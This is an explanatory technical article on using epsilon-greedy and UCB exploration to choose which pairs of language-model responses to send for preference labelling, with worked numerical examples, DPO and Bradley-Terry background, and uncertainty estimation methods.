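# Epsilon-greedy and UCB exploration when collecting preference data for language models

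## How preference labels are collected and used

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. A person reads two responses that the model wrote for the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like it more likely. Each such judgement is a label. Labels cost money and take time, so a project has a label budget, which is the number of labels it can pay for. Because the model can write any number of responses to a prompt, someone has to choose which two to label.

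Epsilon-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound) are two rules for choosing which responses to compare. Both come from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality. Epsilon-greedy compares the responses that look best so far, but at a fixed rate it compares a random pair instead. UCB adds a bonus to a response's estimated quality when there is little evidence about it. Both rules make sense only when labels arrive over time, so that earlier labels can guide the choice of later pairs, which is not the case in the best-known method of training on preferences.

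### Fixed datasets and the collection loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to label them, and finally train the model on those labels. Every pair comes from the model before preference training, which is called the reference policy. A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. As training moves the policy away from this starting point, the labels eventually cover responses that it seldom produces.

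The alternative is a loop, which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, set out as a short algorithm:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Let the current policy write several responses to each prompt. These form the candidate pool.
3. Choose one or more pairs from each pool.
4. Ask a judge, human or model, which response in each pair is better.
5. Update the policy on the new labels and start again with the updated policy.

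Epsilon-greedy and UCB act in step 3, where there are many possible pairs of responses to choose from. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generated sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts per batch, giving 120 possible pairs per prompt, and collected one label per prompt. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used pools of 100 responses, which give 4,950 pairs. In both experiments, the labels came from a reward model instead of people. A reward model is fitted to labels and gives each response a score. Both teams built theirs on a much larger language model than the one under study, so that its preferences would be more complex than the learner's model of them.

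Some schedules fall between one fixed dataset and a full loop, refreshing the policy now and then. In the periodic version that Asghari and colleagues tested, one policy supplies the responses for 400 batches (25,600 labels), training then restarts on everything collected so far, and the new policy supplies the next 400. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, varying only how many training steps passed before the model that writes the responses was updated to match the model in training. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two systems' responses, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons after a correction for length. After training, the win rate was 53.2% when the response-writing model was never updated, 81.6% when it was updated every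 ten steps, and 83.1% when it was updated at every step. Updating every ten steps therefore achieved nearly all of the gain. Because a reward model scored every response at no labelling cost, these figures measure final quality, not how many labels a loop saves.

This kind of loop produces both new responses and new labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) come close to separating the effects of the two. Both of their methods start from the same preference labels. The offline method trains the policy on them directly, while the online method fits a preference model to them and uses it to judge fresh responses from the current policy. At equal distance from the reference policy, the online method generally did better on four datasets. Fresh responses can therefore help even when no one collects more labels,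 and "online" in a paper's title does not imply that people were giving judgements during training. Often a model gives them instead. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which a language model labels two new responses at each training step because human labels would cost too much.

Collecting labels in an online loop does not always work better than training on a fixed dataset. *CroCo* (2026) reports a test with sixteen responses per prompt and an outside reward model as judge. By step 200, the model trained on a fixed dataset scored roughly 0.6 above the baseline, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper's explanation is that the policy keeps adapting to the judge's biases, and each round of new scores amplifies them. This problem applies most to loops with a frozen model as judge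 and less to those where people keep supplying labels, though people have biases too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds that Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved when trained on pairs written by a quite different model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference training on a model's own output is limited by what that model produces. A rule for choosing pairs cannot find a good response if the candidate pool has none.

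### What a label measures

To learn from labels, one needs an assumption about how judges make them. Nearly all the work on this subject uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response y to a prompt an underlying reward r(y) and lets the gap between two rewards set the odds:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 0.2 gives it only 55%. Labels are therefore noisy, especially for close pairs. At 55%, it would take nearly 400 labels on the same two responses before an ordinary 95% confidence interval could be expected to exclude 50%.

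The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Such functions also have the same best policy under the training objective given below, so training doesn't need the absolute level of the rewards. But a reward of 1.0 has no meaning on its own, and researchers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the average reward zero. A label also doesn't show whether the two responses were both excellent or both poor.

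### From labels to a trained policy

The usual objective rewards quality and charges for change:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that the policy π writes for them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward responses whose scores mean little. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Theoretical papers often write η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

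For any given reward function, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

The best policy shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards responses with higher reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.2. The best policy produces the higher-reward response 1.22 times as often as the other when β = 1, and 7.4 times as often when β = 0.1.

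Developers train this policy in one of two ways. The older way first fits a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the labels, which is the same as maximising the probability of the observed choices under Bradley-Terry. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses whose scores are high after the KL penalty is subtracted.

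Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best policy backwards, for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the labels and nothing else:

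−log σ( β log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] ).

Lowering the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy also acts as a reward model, since β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] gives a score for any response.

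Either route can be used for the update in step 5 of the loop, and it is unsettled which works better. Asghari and colleagues could not make any version without a reward model competitive with their best version, while Lanchantin and colleagues got strong results with DPO. But they still used a separate reward model to rank the responses, and this ranking determined which pair the policy trained on. Both routes need an estimate of reward to choose pairs, whether it comes from a separate model or from the policy itself.

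### The choice of a pair as a dueling bandit

The standard mathematical description of step 3 is the contextual dueling bandit. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) developed it with web search in mind, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. In each round, the learner receives a prompt (the context) and chooses two responses (the actions), and a noisy comparison between them (the duel) produces a winner. The learner observes only which response won, not the margin of victory or the absolute quality of either response. It also gets no direct judgement of the responses left in the pool.

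Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards rank all responses to a prompt, so the best response is the one with the highest reward. But a population's preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Dudík and colleagues avoid assuming a ranking by replacing the single best action with a random mixture of actions that wins at least half its duels against any opponent. Such a mixture always exists. Most of the theory of epsilon-greedy and UCB for language models makes the simplifying Bradley-Terry assumption.

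A learner choosing which responses to have labeled faces the trade-off between exploitation and exploration that is central to bandit research. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines exploitation as playing the options that have done well so far, and exploration as trying others whose quality is not yet precisely known and which may turn out better. When collecting preference labels, the learner exploits by requesting a comparison between two responses with high estimated quality. It explores by requesting a label for a response whose estimate is uncertain, though the label may only confirm that the response is poor.

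How much that risk matters depends on who reads the responses. Liu and colleagues distinguish a live product, which sometimes asks its users to compare two responses, from a project that pays annotators. A bad response hurts the product every time a user sees it, but paid annotators can read any number of bad responses without harm as long as the final model is good. Regret, the bandit researcher's measure of lost quality, is defined differently in the two cases.

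Two simple strategies serve as baselines for more complex ones. Passive sampling draws two responses from the current policy and has them labelled, with no selection between candidates. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the language model as standard practice. Picking a pair uniformly at random from a candidate pool is equivalent, because the pool consists of independent draws from the policy. The "random" strategy in Oh and colleagues' experiments is therefore passive sampling, as is the plain online method of Asghari and colleagues, which takes two of its sixteen responses at random. Passive sampling still responds to feedback, because each update shifts the policy towards preferred responses and the next pair is drawn from the shifted policy.

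Greedy sampling chooses responses using the current reward estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty and no added random choices. In its simplest form, it takes the two responses with the highest estimated rewards from a candidate pool. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term slightly differently. Their first response comes from the policy that would be optimal under the KL penalty if the current estimates were correct, and the second comes from the reference policy. The responses are still random because both policies are probability distributions, but the method adds no further randomness for exploration.

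### Four responses and one label

A small example makes the choice concrete. One prompt has a candidate pool of four responses. From the labels collected so far, a reward model supplies an estimated reward for each, on a common scale with a fixed zero point, together with a standard error, the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. (Getting trustworthy standard errors out of a neural network is a problem in itself.)

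| Response | Estimated reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.1 |

Responses A and B have the highest estimated rewards, and both estimates are fairly certain. D is almost certainly the worst. C's rank is less certain. A has an estimated 62% chance of beating C, but that chance rises to 75% if C's true reward is one standard error below its estimate and falls to 48% if it is one standard error above. The four responses make six possible pairs, and the budget allows only one label for this prompt, so the collector has to choose which pair to show the judge.

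## Epsilon-greedy: random comparisons at a fixed rate

With epsilon-greedy, the collector compares A and B, which have the highest estimated rewards, on most queries. On the remaining fraction ε, called the exploration rate, the collector compares a random pair from A, B, C and D.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option at a time, sees a numerical reward for it and keeps the average reward of each option so far. Lin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing*, describes the choice as a coin flip:

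- with probability 1 − ε, take the option with the highest average;
- with probability ε, take any option at random.

The random draw can also pick the current leader, so with ten options and ε = 0.1, the learner chooses the leader 91% of the time and each other option 1% of the time.

Without random exploration, a learner can permanently abandon the best option after early bad luck. If that option happens to give a low reward on its first trial, its average can fall below another option's, and the learner stops trying it, so the average never recovers. Lin describes a textbook simulation with ten options and 1,000 rounds that compared exploration rates of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Higher rates produced more reward in the long run, while the lower rates sometimes led early on but levelled off at a lower reward. In a long enough run, however, ε = 0.01 would overtake ε = 0.1, because it can choose the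 best of ten options up to 99.1% of the time, compared with at most 91% for ε = 0.1.

### From single options to pairs

A preference label compares two responses, so epsilon-greedy can explore in three ways. With probability epsilon, it can replace both responses at random, replace only one, or change the distribution that the responses come from.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, replace the whole pair with a random one with probability ε. Otherwise, they compare the current best option with its empirically strongest opponent. Each option combines a system prompt with a reasoning strategy for a deployed model, and they use the labels to find the best combination, not to train the model. The same rule applies unchanged to a pool of candidate responses, where A's strongest opponent is B if estimated rewards rank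 the responses.

Replacing one response means keeping A and, with probability ε, drawing its opponent at random. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) has a similar baseline, which in every round compares a randomly drawn summary with one kept from the previous round. With ε = 0.1 and a random opponent from B, C and D, C is compared with A in 3.3% of queries. Replacing the whole pair puts C in 5% of queries, but compares it with A in only 1.7%. Comparisons of C with B or D still help, since B and D have well-measured rewards, but they are less direct evidence of whether C should replace A.

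The mixture version needs no pool or ranking. The collector samples responses from the current policy π with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution q, such as the reference policy, with probability ε, so each response follows the mixture (1 − ε)π + εq. The collector should choose between π and q once per pair. If it chooses separately for each response with ε = 0.1, 19% of pairs contain at least one response from q, instead of the intended 10%.

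Some methods mix two distributions without choosing between them at random. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies existing methods by which policy generates each response. One method draws both responses from the current policy, and another always draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The greedy sampling of Wu and colleagues works the second way. Half of all responses then come from the reference policy, and lowering that share would require changing the method.

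### What "random" means when the options are texts

In a bandit with ten options, epsilon-greedy can explore by picking one of the ten at random. A language model's options are all possible texts, and a uniformly random text is almost certainly gibberish. A model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 texts of 100 tokens. If 100 tokens would make sense at each position, the chance that a uniformly random text makes sense throughout is 1 in 10^300. A judge comparing two random texts would almost always be choosing between gibberish and gibberish, and comparing a random text with A would show only that A is better than gibberish.

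Random choice therefore needs a set of sensible texts to choose from. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (2019) refined a ranking of summaries through user feedback. For each topic, it built 10,000 candidate summaries by picking whole sentences at random from the source documents. People had written every sentence, so even a bad summary was readable. A language model's candidate pool serves the same purpose, because the model wrote every response in it.

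When epsilon-greedy chooses pairs from a candidate pool, its random picks amount to passive sampling, so it samples greedily on a fraction 1 − ε of the queries and passively on the rest.

It also means that a larger pool does not help the random step find rare responses. If the policy produces a certain kind of good response 1% of the time, a pool of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, and a pool of 100 does so 63% of the time. But a random pair includes one about 2% of the time regardless of pool size. With ε = 0.1, exploration reaches such a response about once in 500 queries. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues for large pools because extra responses are cheap and labels are expensive. Under epsilon-greedy, only the greedy step benefits from a larger pool, and only if the reward model already gives the rare response a high score.

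Drawing the random responses from the reference policy lets the collector recover responses that the trained policy has stopped writing, but not responses that neither model would write. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on fixed datasets as limited to behaviour that the initial model and its preference data support well. Exploration that samples from the initial model has much of the same limit.

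### Sampling temperature and passive sampling

A more familiar way to get varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature. Doubling it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A 90%/10% split between two tokens becomes 75%/25%, and a 99%/1% split becomes 91%/9%. The same setting therefore produces a lot of variation where the probabilities were spread out and little where one token dominated, and it doesn't reserve a fixed share of queries for exploration. It also affects every response, including those that the collector wanted to be as good as possible, whereas epsilon-greedy leaves a fraction 1 − ε of the queries unchanged.

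Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a related method, Boltzmann exploration, which tends to select responses with higher estimated reward. In its usual form, each response's chance of selection is proportional to e^(estimated reward / temperature). At a temperature of 1, a single draw from the four responses has a 39% chance of selecting A, 32% for B, 24% for C and 5% for D. D is selected far less often than C because its estimated reward is lower. That is sensible, but the method doesn't take uncertainty into account. If C's standard error fell from 0.6 to 0.1, its chance of selection would still be 24%.

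Passive sampling also explores, but at no set rate. Two draws from a policy that spreads its probability widely will often differ in interesting ways. As training concentrates the policy on a few responses, the draws become more alike and exploration declines, whether or not the concentration was justified. Epsilon-greedy on a candidate pool keeps its rate at ε, but its random pairs also become more alike because the pool comes from the same policy. Drawing the random responses from the reference policy avoids this problem because the reference policy does not change.

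### The four responses with ε = 0.1

Suppose the collector sets ε = 0.1 and queries a judge many times about the one prompt with the four responses. In 100 queries, about 90 compare A and B because the greedy step chose them. The other ten are random picks from the six possible pairs, so each pair, including A and B, comes up about 1.7 times on average.

C and D each belong to three of the six pairs, so each appears in half of the random queries, or 5% of all queries. The rule gives them the same number of labels even though C might be the best of the four and D is almost certainly the worst.

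C has a 5% chance of appearing in each query, so it first appears after 20 queries on average, but there is a 5% chance that it has not appeared after 58. Labels on C can then change its estimate, and if the estimate rises above B's 0.8, the greedy step starts comparing C with A on most queries.

The average wait before a response outside the top two is compared grows in proportion to the number of responses, N. A random pair includes a given response with probability 2/N, and a fraction ε of queries use random pairs, so the wait averages N/(2ε) queries. With ε = 0.1, that is 80 queries for 16 responses and 500 for 100.

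These counts assume repeated queries about the same responses to the same prompt, which the collection loop rarely makes. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, each prompt gets one label, so a response left out of that comparison usually can't be labeled later. However, the same kind of response can recur across prompts, such as one that asks a clarifying question before answering. If every pool of sixteen contained one response of that kind, a random pair would include it after 80 queries on average, a little over one of their batches. This helps only if the reward model generalizes from a label on one prompt to similar responses on others.

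### Setting the rate and lowering it

No formula gives the right ε unless the collector knows how far apart the options are, and in practice people often pick a round number. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models, includes epsilon-greedy with a default ε of 0.1. The waiting-time calculation is a slightly better basis for choosing ε. If a collector has 1,000 labels and wants each kind of response in a pool of sixteen to appear in at least ten random comparisons on average, then 1,000 × ε × 2/16 must be at least 10, so ε must be at least 0.08.

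A constant rate wastes queries late on, when the collector knows far more about the responses than at the start but still spends the same share of queries on random pairs. This is also why the cumulative regret of a fixed ε keeps growing in proportion to the number of queries. The obvious remedy is to lower the rate over time. Lin gives the common schedule in which ε is proportional to 1/t, where t counts the queries so far. If the rate at query t is 10/t, with a maximum of 1, the first ten queries are all random, the hundredth is random with probability 0.1, and the thousandth with probability 0.01. Over 1,000 queries, about 56 are random, compared with 100 for a fixed ε of 0.1. Over 25,600 queries, about 88 are random, compared with 2,560 for the fixed rate.

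Other schedules lower the rate linearly or in steps, or raise and lower it in cycles when conditions change periodically. A cruder version explores only at the start. Lin notes that decaying schedules have proven guarantees, but that earlier work reported only limited advantages from them.

The 1/t schedule also calls for caution with language models because it suits a fixed set of options, which the learner comes to know better over time. In the collection loop the policy changes, so the pool may end up with kinds of responses that did not exist at the start. If the exploration rate has dropped to 0.0004 by query 25,600, the learner would hardly ever pick them at random. Raising the rate whenever a new policy starts writing the responses seems a better fit, though this is an inference from how the loop works, not an experimental result.

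### Batches and known selection probabilities

The rule's main practical advantage is that a collector only needs to know which two responses score highest and have a source of random numbers. The collector doesn't have to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response, which is difficult for a large neural network.

Epsilon-greedy also works well when labels arrive in batches with no update in between, as they usually do. The algorithm of Oh and colleagues, for example, can collect labels on several pairs per prompt before it updates the policy. If a rule with no randomness chose ten pairs for one prompt, one at a time and without new labels, it would choose the same pair ten times unless repeats were forbidden. With ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy has a 65% chance of taking at least one of the ten from its random step. Random choices also need no coordination, so many annotators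 can work in parallel.

Epsilon-greedy's least discussed advantage is that the collector knows the probability of every choice. In the example, the rule picks A and B with probability 0.9 + 0.1/6, or 91.7%, and each other pair with probability 1.7%. A collector who records these probabilities can later correct for the imbalance by weighting each label in inverse proportion to its probability. To estimate something about all six pairs equally, such as how often the reward model disagrees with the judge, the collector gives a label on A and B a weight of 0.18 and a label on any other pair a weight of 10. The weighted average is then unbiased, no matter how uneven the collection was.

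*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) evaluates models from preference labels using the probability that each pair was chosen, given the prompt. When the labelling rule is known by design, the analyst can use the true probabilities instead of estimating them. With at most one labelled pair per prompt, estimating them means fitting a classifier with one class for every pair and one for "no label", which is 121 classes for sixteen items.

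Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Of 1,000 labels in the example, about 83 have a weight of 10 and dominate the average. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample is about as precise as 120 labels on purely random pairs. Labelling random pairs would be more efficient if the only purpose were to measure the reward model, but reweighting uses labels already collected for training, so it requires no extra ones. Greedy sampling on a fixed pool doesn't allow this kind of measurement, because it gives most pairs a probability of zero and no weight can make up for pairs that nobody labelled.

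A simpler check uses only the random queries. The collector records which queries were assigned a random pair and, before training on their labels, counts how often the reward model predicted the winner. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses. The greedy queries would give a biased estimate, because selecting responses with high scores favors those that the reward model overrates. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 random labels and under 2 points with 2,560.

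### Exploring without regard to what is known

The weakness in this example is that the random step picks C and D equally often, even though the collector has good evidence that D is bad and very little evidence about C. Of the ten random queries in every hundred, on average only 3.3 compare C with A or B, and another 1.7 compare A with B, which the greedy step already does.

Simulations by Hu and colleagues show how many labels random comparisons can waste. The first test had sixteen options, giving 120 possible pairs, and drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model in which the better of two neighbouring options won about 53% of the time. Each method had to name the best option with 95% confidence, using at most 30,000 labels. A rule based on upper confidence bounds succeeded, as did two other adaptive methods. Epsilon-greedy failed, as did choosing pairs at random or in strict rotation. A further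 test had 32 options and 496 pairs, but six measured features determined each option's quality, so a label on one option also carried information about others. The simple strategies did reasonably well there despite the larger number of pairs. Preference collection with a reward model that generalises across responses is closer to this second case, which suggests that random choice wastes fewer labels there than in the test with sixteen unrelated options.

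The closest evidence from preference training concerns the choice of questions rather than responses. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) group questions into clusters and use an upper-confidence rule to decide which cluster to draw from next. One of their baselines resembles epsilon-greedy, taking questions from the highest-scoring clusters and periodically from a random other cluster. On three models, this baseline's average benchmark accuracy was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points above that of purely greedy selection, and the upper-confidence rule added another 1.3 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the baseline's fixed schedule, which wastes computation on clusters of little value if it explores too often and leaves the data concentrated in a few clusters if it explores too rarely.

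The argument for epsilon-greedy is that errors in uncertainty estimates cannot affect it, because it does not use them. Suppose the reward model reported a standard error of 0.1 for C when the correct figure was 0.6. A rule that favours uncertain responses would then give C no priority, whereas epsilon-greedy would still put it in 5% of queries. Such errors are a real concern. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls an earlier method of choosing queries by uncertainty a crude approximation, and notes that it made performance worse on some tasks in its original experiments. Even an accurate measure of uncertainty can be the wrong one to use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that one common criterion amounts to choosing the queries whose answers are expected to be most random. Under Bradley-Terry,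 those are pairs of equally good responses, where the judge's choice is a coin toss however many labels the collector already has.

This defence weakens as the pool grows. Each response is guaranteed a 2ε/N share of queries, which at ε = 0.1 is 5% with four responses but only 0.2% with 100. A collector could raise this share by leaving obviously bad responses out of the random draw. In the example, leaving out D would raise C's share from 5% to 6.7%. But C also has a lower estimate than A and B, and the reason to drop only D is that its low estimate is reliable while C's is not. The collector would need standard errors to tell the two apart, and epsilon-greedy was supposed to work without them.

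## UCB: a bonus for uncertain responses

UCB uses the standard errors that epsilon-greedy leaves out. It adds a bonus of c times the standard error to each response's estimated reward, and the collector compares the responses with the highest totals. Response C gets a large bonus because its standard error is large, and response D gets a small one. Each total is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true reward is unlikely to exceed. Researchers call this optimism because the collector acts as if an uncertain response were as good as the evidence allows.

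### The UCB1 index

The standard version for ordinary bandits is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The learner picks one option at a time and sees a reward between 0 and 1. As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, sets out the procedure, the learner tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

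average reward of option j + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where n is the number of choices so far and n_j is the number of times the learner has chosen option j. After 100 choices, the bonus is 0.96 for an option with ten trials and 0.43 for one with fifty. If the learner ignores an option, n_j stays the same while n grows, so the bonus slowly rises until the learner tries the option again. An unlucky first trial therefore can't bury a good option for ever, as it can under greedy sampling.

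Optimism works because the learner corrects overestimates by acting on them. If an option's upper bound is too high, the learner picks it, the new rewards move the option's average towards its true value, and the bonus shrinks.

The proof by Auer and colleagues makes this exact. Take an option j whose true mean is lower than the best option's by Δ. UCB1 can choose j only in one of three situations:

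- the best option's average is below its true mean by more than its bonus;
- j's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus;
- j's bonus is larger than Δ/2.

The bonus is wide enough that misleading averages lead to fewer than five choices of the worse option j in expectation, however long the learner continues. Otherwise, the learner chooses j only while its bonus exceeds Δ/2, which is no longer the case after 8 ln n / Δ² trials of j. Over 100,000 choices, that allows about 1,020 trials for an option that is worse than the best by 0.3 and 9,200 for one that is worse by 0.1. UCB1 therefore mostly explores options that are hard to tell from the best, whereas epsilon-greedy's random step tries all options equally often.

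The proof uses a very large bonus. For an option that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the bonus is 7.4 standard errors after 1,000 choices. Auer and colleagues also tried UCB1-Tuned, which scales the bonus to the observed variance and would use 2.6 standard errors in the same case. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a guarantee for it. People who use UCB in practice therefore have reason to choose c by experiment rather than from a theorem.

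Those experiments also included epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that falls as 1/n. They covered seven problems with two or ten options, and each run lasted 100,000 choices. Epsilon-greedy almost always did best when Auer and colleagues tuned its rate to the problem, but its performance usually dropped quickly when the rate was wrong. The tuning used the true gap between the best and second-best options, which a real learner would not know. UCB1-Tuned performed nearly as well as the well-tuned epsilon-greedy in most cases without problem-specific tuning. Epsilon-greedy did worse on two of the ten-option problems, which Auer and colleagues attributed to it exploring all the inferior options equally.

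### The four responses with c = 1.5

With c = 1.5, C's bonus is 0.9 and the other three responses get 0.15 each. The table shows the upper bounds for several values of c and the pair that the collector compares if it takes the top two.

| c | A | B | C | D | Pair compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −1.00 | A and B |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.95 | A and B |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.92 | A and C |
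| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.40 | −0.85 | C and A |

At c = 1.5, UCB immediately compares C with A and does not select D. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 compares C with A in only 1.7% of queries. When c drops below 1, C's upper bound falls below A's, but UCB still compares the two. When c drops below 0.6, C's upper bound also falls below B's, so UCB compares A with B, exactly as greedy sampling does.

Suppose C's true reward is 0.5. Its estimate then stays roughly the same while its standard error falls. C drops out of the top two when the standard error reaches 0.3, because its upper bound, 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3, then equals B's upper bound of 0.95. Under Bradley-Terry, if we treat A's reward as known, each comparison with A adds p(1 − p) to the inverse of C's squared standard error, where p is the chance that C wins. Here p(1 − p) is about 0.235, so C drops out after about 35 comparisons. Epsilon-greedy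 would need about 700 queries to show C to the judge 35 times. If C were instead better than A, its estimate would rise and keep it in the top two even as its bonus shrank.

### When every response is new

This calculation is unrealistic because it involves labeling the same prompt 35 times, and each prompt usually gets a single label. Every response in the pool therefore has a count of zero when the collector chooses a pair. The UCB1 formula would give them all an infinite bonus, so the collector couldn't use it to choose between them.

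So the evidence about a response has to come from labels on similar responses to other prompts. The usual way to define "similar" is to describe each response y to a prompt x by a list of numbers φ(x,y), called its features. These are typically the activations in the last layer of a language model. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, each label is evidence about the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

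The uncertainty of a comparison between y and y′ is then

‖d‖ under V⁻¹ = √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d), where d = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′).

The formula uses the difference d because a label depends only on the difference between two rewards, so any feature that both responses share cancels out. The data matrix V starts as λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, and each labelled pair with feature difference dᵢ adds dᵢdᵢᵀ to it. V is therefore large in directions where many labelled pairs differed, and its inverse is large in directions where few did. The square root puts the result on the scale of a standard error.

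For example, suppose there are two features: how detailed a response is, and whether it asks a clarifying question before answering. With λ = 1, suppose also that the judge has compared 100 pairs that differed only by one unit of detail and one pair that differed only in asking a question. V then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs only by one unit of detail has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or 0.10, while a pair that differs only in the question has an uncertainty of √(1/2), or 0.71. Two responses with identical features have an uncertainty of zero, however unusual both are, because comparing them gives no information about the weights. Nine more labels on pairs that differ only in the question would reduce the second uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.30, and each label could come from a different prompt.

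The cancellation matters when the collector adds bonuses to single responses rather than pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, computes a standard error for each response. It then bounds the probability that one response beats another by setting one's upper bound against the other's lower bound. With c = 1.5, this puts C's chance of beating A between 18% and 63%. These limits are wider than necessary if A and C share a poorly understood feature. If every response in a pool asked a clarifying question, each would have a large standard error, but no comparison within the pool would show whether asking is a good idea.

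The data matrix above also leaves out a weight that the full calculation for Bradley-Terry labels applies to each pair. This weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. It is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.1 when one response wins 88% of the time, because a judge's choice gives less information when it is easy to predict. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights. They change whenever the reward model changes, so including them would require the collector to rebuild the matrix from all past labels after each update. A larger c can make up for the average size of the missing weights, but the simplified matrix still treats a lopsided comparison as if it were as informative as a close one.

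### Estimating uncertainty in a language model

With last-layer features, this formula gives standard errors for very little extra computation. The collector keeps the language model fixed, fits one weight per feature and updates a single matrix as labels come in. The bonus therefore depends on what the features capture. If the last layer does not represent some property that judges care about, responses that differ only in that property get no bonus for the difference. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. When the fixed model was a general-purpose one, they did worse than methods that also adjust the rest of the network.

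Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. The developer uses the average of their scores as the estimate and the standard deviation as the standard error. The models' scores become similar where labels are plentiful, but elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences. Training full copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most methods vary only a small part of it. Some train several sets of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. Others run a single model several times, switching off different random parts each time (dropout), and treat each run as a member of the ensemble.

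An epistemic neural network, in the form used for preference collection, combines one large frozen network with many small networks called heads. Each head computes a reward from the large network's last-layer features. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, as opposed to disagreement among judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and retrained them after every batch of 64 prompts. The heads would otherwise drift towards the same answer, so the training loss penalizes each one for moving away from its own random starting point. This penalty weakens as labels accumulate.

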